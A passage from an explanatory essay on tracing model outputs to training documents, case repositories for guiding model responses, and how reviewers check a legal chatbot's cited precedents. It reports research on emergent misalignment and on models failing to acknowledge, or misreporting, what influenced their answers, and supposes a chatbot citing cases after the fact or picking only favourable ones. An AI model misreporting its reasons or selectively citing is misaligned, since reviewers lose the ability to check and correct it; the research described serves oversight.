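The gradient *g*ⱼ measures how much a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on document *j*, and *g*ᵢ does the same for the query and response. The score is large when training on the document would shift the parameters in a way that also affects the response. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the training error rises as the parameters change. Dividing by it gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise that error.

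These scores can be positive or negative. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked 5 million documents for each of 100 queries. Documents at the top of a ranking made the model's answer more likely, and those at the bottom made it less likely. The bottom documents are the closest equivalent to contrary precedents, so a display of only the top documents would leave them out.

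The exact definition also works poorly for repeated claims. If a thousand pages make the same claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each has almost no influence even though the model learned the claim from them together. A reviewer trying to trace a widely copied error, such as the recidivism figure in *McKune*, might therefore find no influential source.

Anders and colleagues compared influence with similarity for 100 prompts, 100,000 documents and six small models. For the model OLMo2-1B, an average of 11 of the 100 most influential documents were also among the 100 most similar. Two unrelated rankings would share about 0.1 documents on average. The overlap ranged from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. For a prompt about opening locked doors, the third most similar document was an irrelevant page about Scrum, a project management method, which ranked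 9,772nd for influence.

So the most similar documents are usually not the most influential ones, but the 11% figure is rough. Anders and colleagues measured similarity by shared words, not meaning. Their influence scores are also estimates, and the overlap fell to 1% when they used a less compute-intensive estimate without the Hessian. They calculate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 high-end processors. Shortlisting documents by similarity and then ranking them by influence would take less computation, but it would miss many influential documents.

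Researchers can test these methods more directly by adding known source documents to the training data. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses models trained on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. A tracing method must identify which article a response came from, and the candidates include misleading documents on the same topic.

### Finding bad training data

Tracing methods have been good at finding harmful training examples in automated tests. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned models on a mix of 250 harmful examples and 4,750 clean ones. Given a harmful response, its method identified the harmful examples with nearly 100% precision.

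Retraining is a stronger test, because removing the most influential examples should change the model's behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely. Filtering the examples by influence score could substantially strengthen or weaken the misalignment. *Concept Influence* (2026) also used retraining to check a ranking of the examples that make a model malicious or sycophantic.

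However, Paulo and colleagues could also identify examples that mattered by scoring how harmful each one was, without looking inside the model. Tracing may therefore add little when bad examples are obviously bad. In all these tests, the researchers started with behaviour they already knew was harmful, and they did not ask anyone to find anything. A reviewer checking a plausible answer does not know whether there is an error to trace.

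### Precedents written on purpose

People can write precedents instead of searching for them in the training data. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a collection of decided cases to guide a model's responses. They tried the process on requests for legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many of them from an online forum. Twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate and which facts affected their choice. The options included refusing to answer, giving general advice, citing specific laws in a specific answer, and asking a follow-up question. A language model then wrote variations on each question, changing one of those facts in each variation. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and edit variations that make no sense.

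One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and shows advertisements. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children played the games and whether the advertisers collected data too. The model wrote three versions, in which the advertisers collect nothing, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Court precedents rarely differ in only one fact, but these versions do, so if people rule differently on two of them, that fact is probably the reason.

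*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this approach with training a model on written principles. A principle such as doing what is "good for humanity" leaves the model to interpret the words, whereas decided cases show what people want in particular situations. Following Sunstein, Caputo says the approach's main difficulty is that an analogy can't supply the criteria for deciding which similarities matter. Caputo has since begun working with the group behind the proposal.

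Sunstein proposes building those criteria from narrow principles that people test against many particular cases. People can agree on a result, and on a limited reason for it, without sharing a deeper theory, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people may agree that an internet service should treat children differently from adults but disagree about why. A model might learn from a set of cases that differ only in the user's age that age matters and at what age the treatment should change. Sunstein later conceded that this approach does not fully settle which analogy to choose.

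Caputo objects that Feng and colleagues' experts choose which facts to vary, so the repository covers only differences the experts already consider important. Caputo would have the public choose principles, a language model generate situations to test them, and people judge the results and explain their judgments. This would bring in more points of view, but members of the public may not realise that a fact such as data sharing has legal consequences, so consulting both groups seems safer than dropping the experts. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used the approach to train a language model.

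### One decision and two recorded cases

Suppose a company requires its legal-advice chatbot to cite a recorded case whenever it decides how much to tell a user. The facts of the two cases below follow Feng and colleagues, but the rulings, the grounds and the new question are hypothetical.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the advertisers collect players' data? | No | Yes, and they share it with the game company | Yes, but they give the company only monthly totals |
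| Ruling | Give a specific answer that names the relevant laws | Give general advice and recommend a lawyer | ? |
| Ground | Only the company's own conduct matters, and the owner has described it | The answer depends on contracts that the owner has not described | |

The chatbot gives the new user a specific answer and cites Case 1. The descriptions of the two recorded cases are almost identical, so a similarity score would be of little help to the reviewer, but the reviewer can challenge the grounds. In the new question the advertisers do collect data, so the company's own conduct may not be the only thing that matters. Someone defending the answer could distinguish Case 2 by pointing out that monthly totals identify nobody. The reviewer could then ask whether the company's contracts allow the advertisers to collect the data.

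If sharing more data makes a specific answer less suitable, the new facts support a specific answer less strongly than those of Case 1 but more strongly than those of Case 2, so neither case settles the matter under the a fortiori rule. The reviewer has to decide, and can record the decision and the reason for it as Case 3. The reviewer can also challenge Case 1, for example because nobody recorded whether children played the game.

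Feng and colleagues describe a complete entry as a case and a judgment about which responses are appropriate. Without added reasons for the judgments, the reviewer would have only two similar cases with different labels.

### When a citation misleads

A chatbot might reach its answer for other reasons and then find a case to cite, as judges can too. Caputo recounts Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Sunstein argues that Justice Holmes really reasoned from a very general principle of public welfare, although he also used analogies to support the result.

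Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether language models report what influenced them. They asked each model factual questions with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing the suggestion, but no more than once in the four tries without it. Nine of the 11 leading models acknowledged only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, acknowledged 71% and 55%, but they also reported being influenced by 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

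Training made models more accurate about what their answers relied on. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, correcting only the final statement of what each answer relied on. They scored each model by averaging the share of influential information it credited and the share of non-influential information it left out, so guessing would score 50%. The four models scored between 49% and 80% before training and between 85% and 90% after. One still made a mistake in about one response in six. The questions were short and factual, so the results may not apply to rulings based on recorded cases.

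If the chatbot reads the recorded cases in its prompt, a reviewer can also run the removal test directly by deleting Case 1 and asking the question several more times. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on Case 1. The case may still justify the answer, but the reviewer knows to look for another cause. If the company instead used the cases to train the chatbot, removing one means training the model again.

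A chatbot might also choose only favourable cases or describe cases favourably. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem by asking 162 people to check AI-generated facts about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People saw the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the facts were wrong.

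| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33.0 |
| Model's justification | 98% | 60% | 25.4 |

People who read the justification accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those who read the article, perhaps partly because Irons and colleagues had told them a different AI would check each answer. The three paragraphs protected people from wrong answers better than the justification did, even though the search program chose them because they were similar to the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The paragraphs came from an accurate article, and a repository full of bad rulings would not protect reviewers as well. But the result suggests that reviewers should see the recorded cases, not just the chatbot's account of them.

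An omitted contrary case is easier to find in a written record than in training data. A program can search the whole record for cases with the opposite ruling and flag any that forces the opposite result. It can also catch invented citations by checking that the cited case exists. But it will miss a contrary case if nobody recorded the fact that makes the case comparable.

The reviewer also has to notice the contrary case. Some of Martens's participants overlooked the conflicting answer because it came second, so a screen should label the contrary case and put it beside the cited one. The experiment on illegal posts gives some reason to expect this to help, since more people overcame the AI's mistake when they saw arguments for and against several provisions. But those people were reading legal arguments, and a recorded case helps in the same way only if its ground explains why the ruling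 went the other way.
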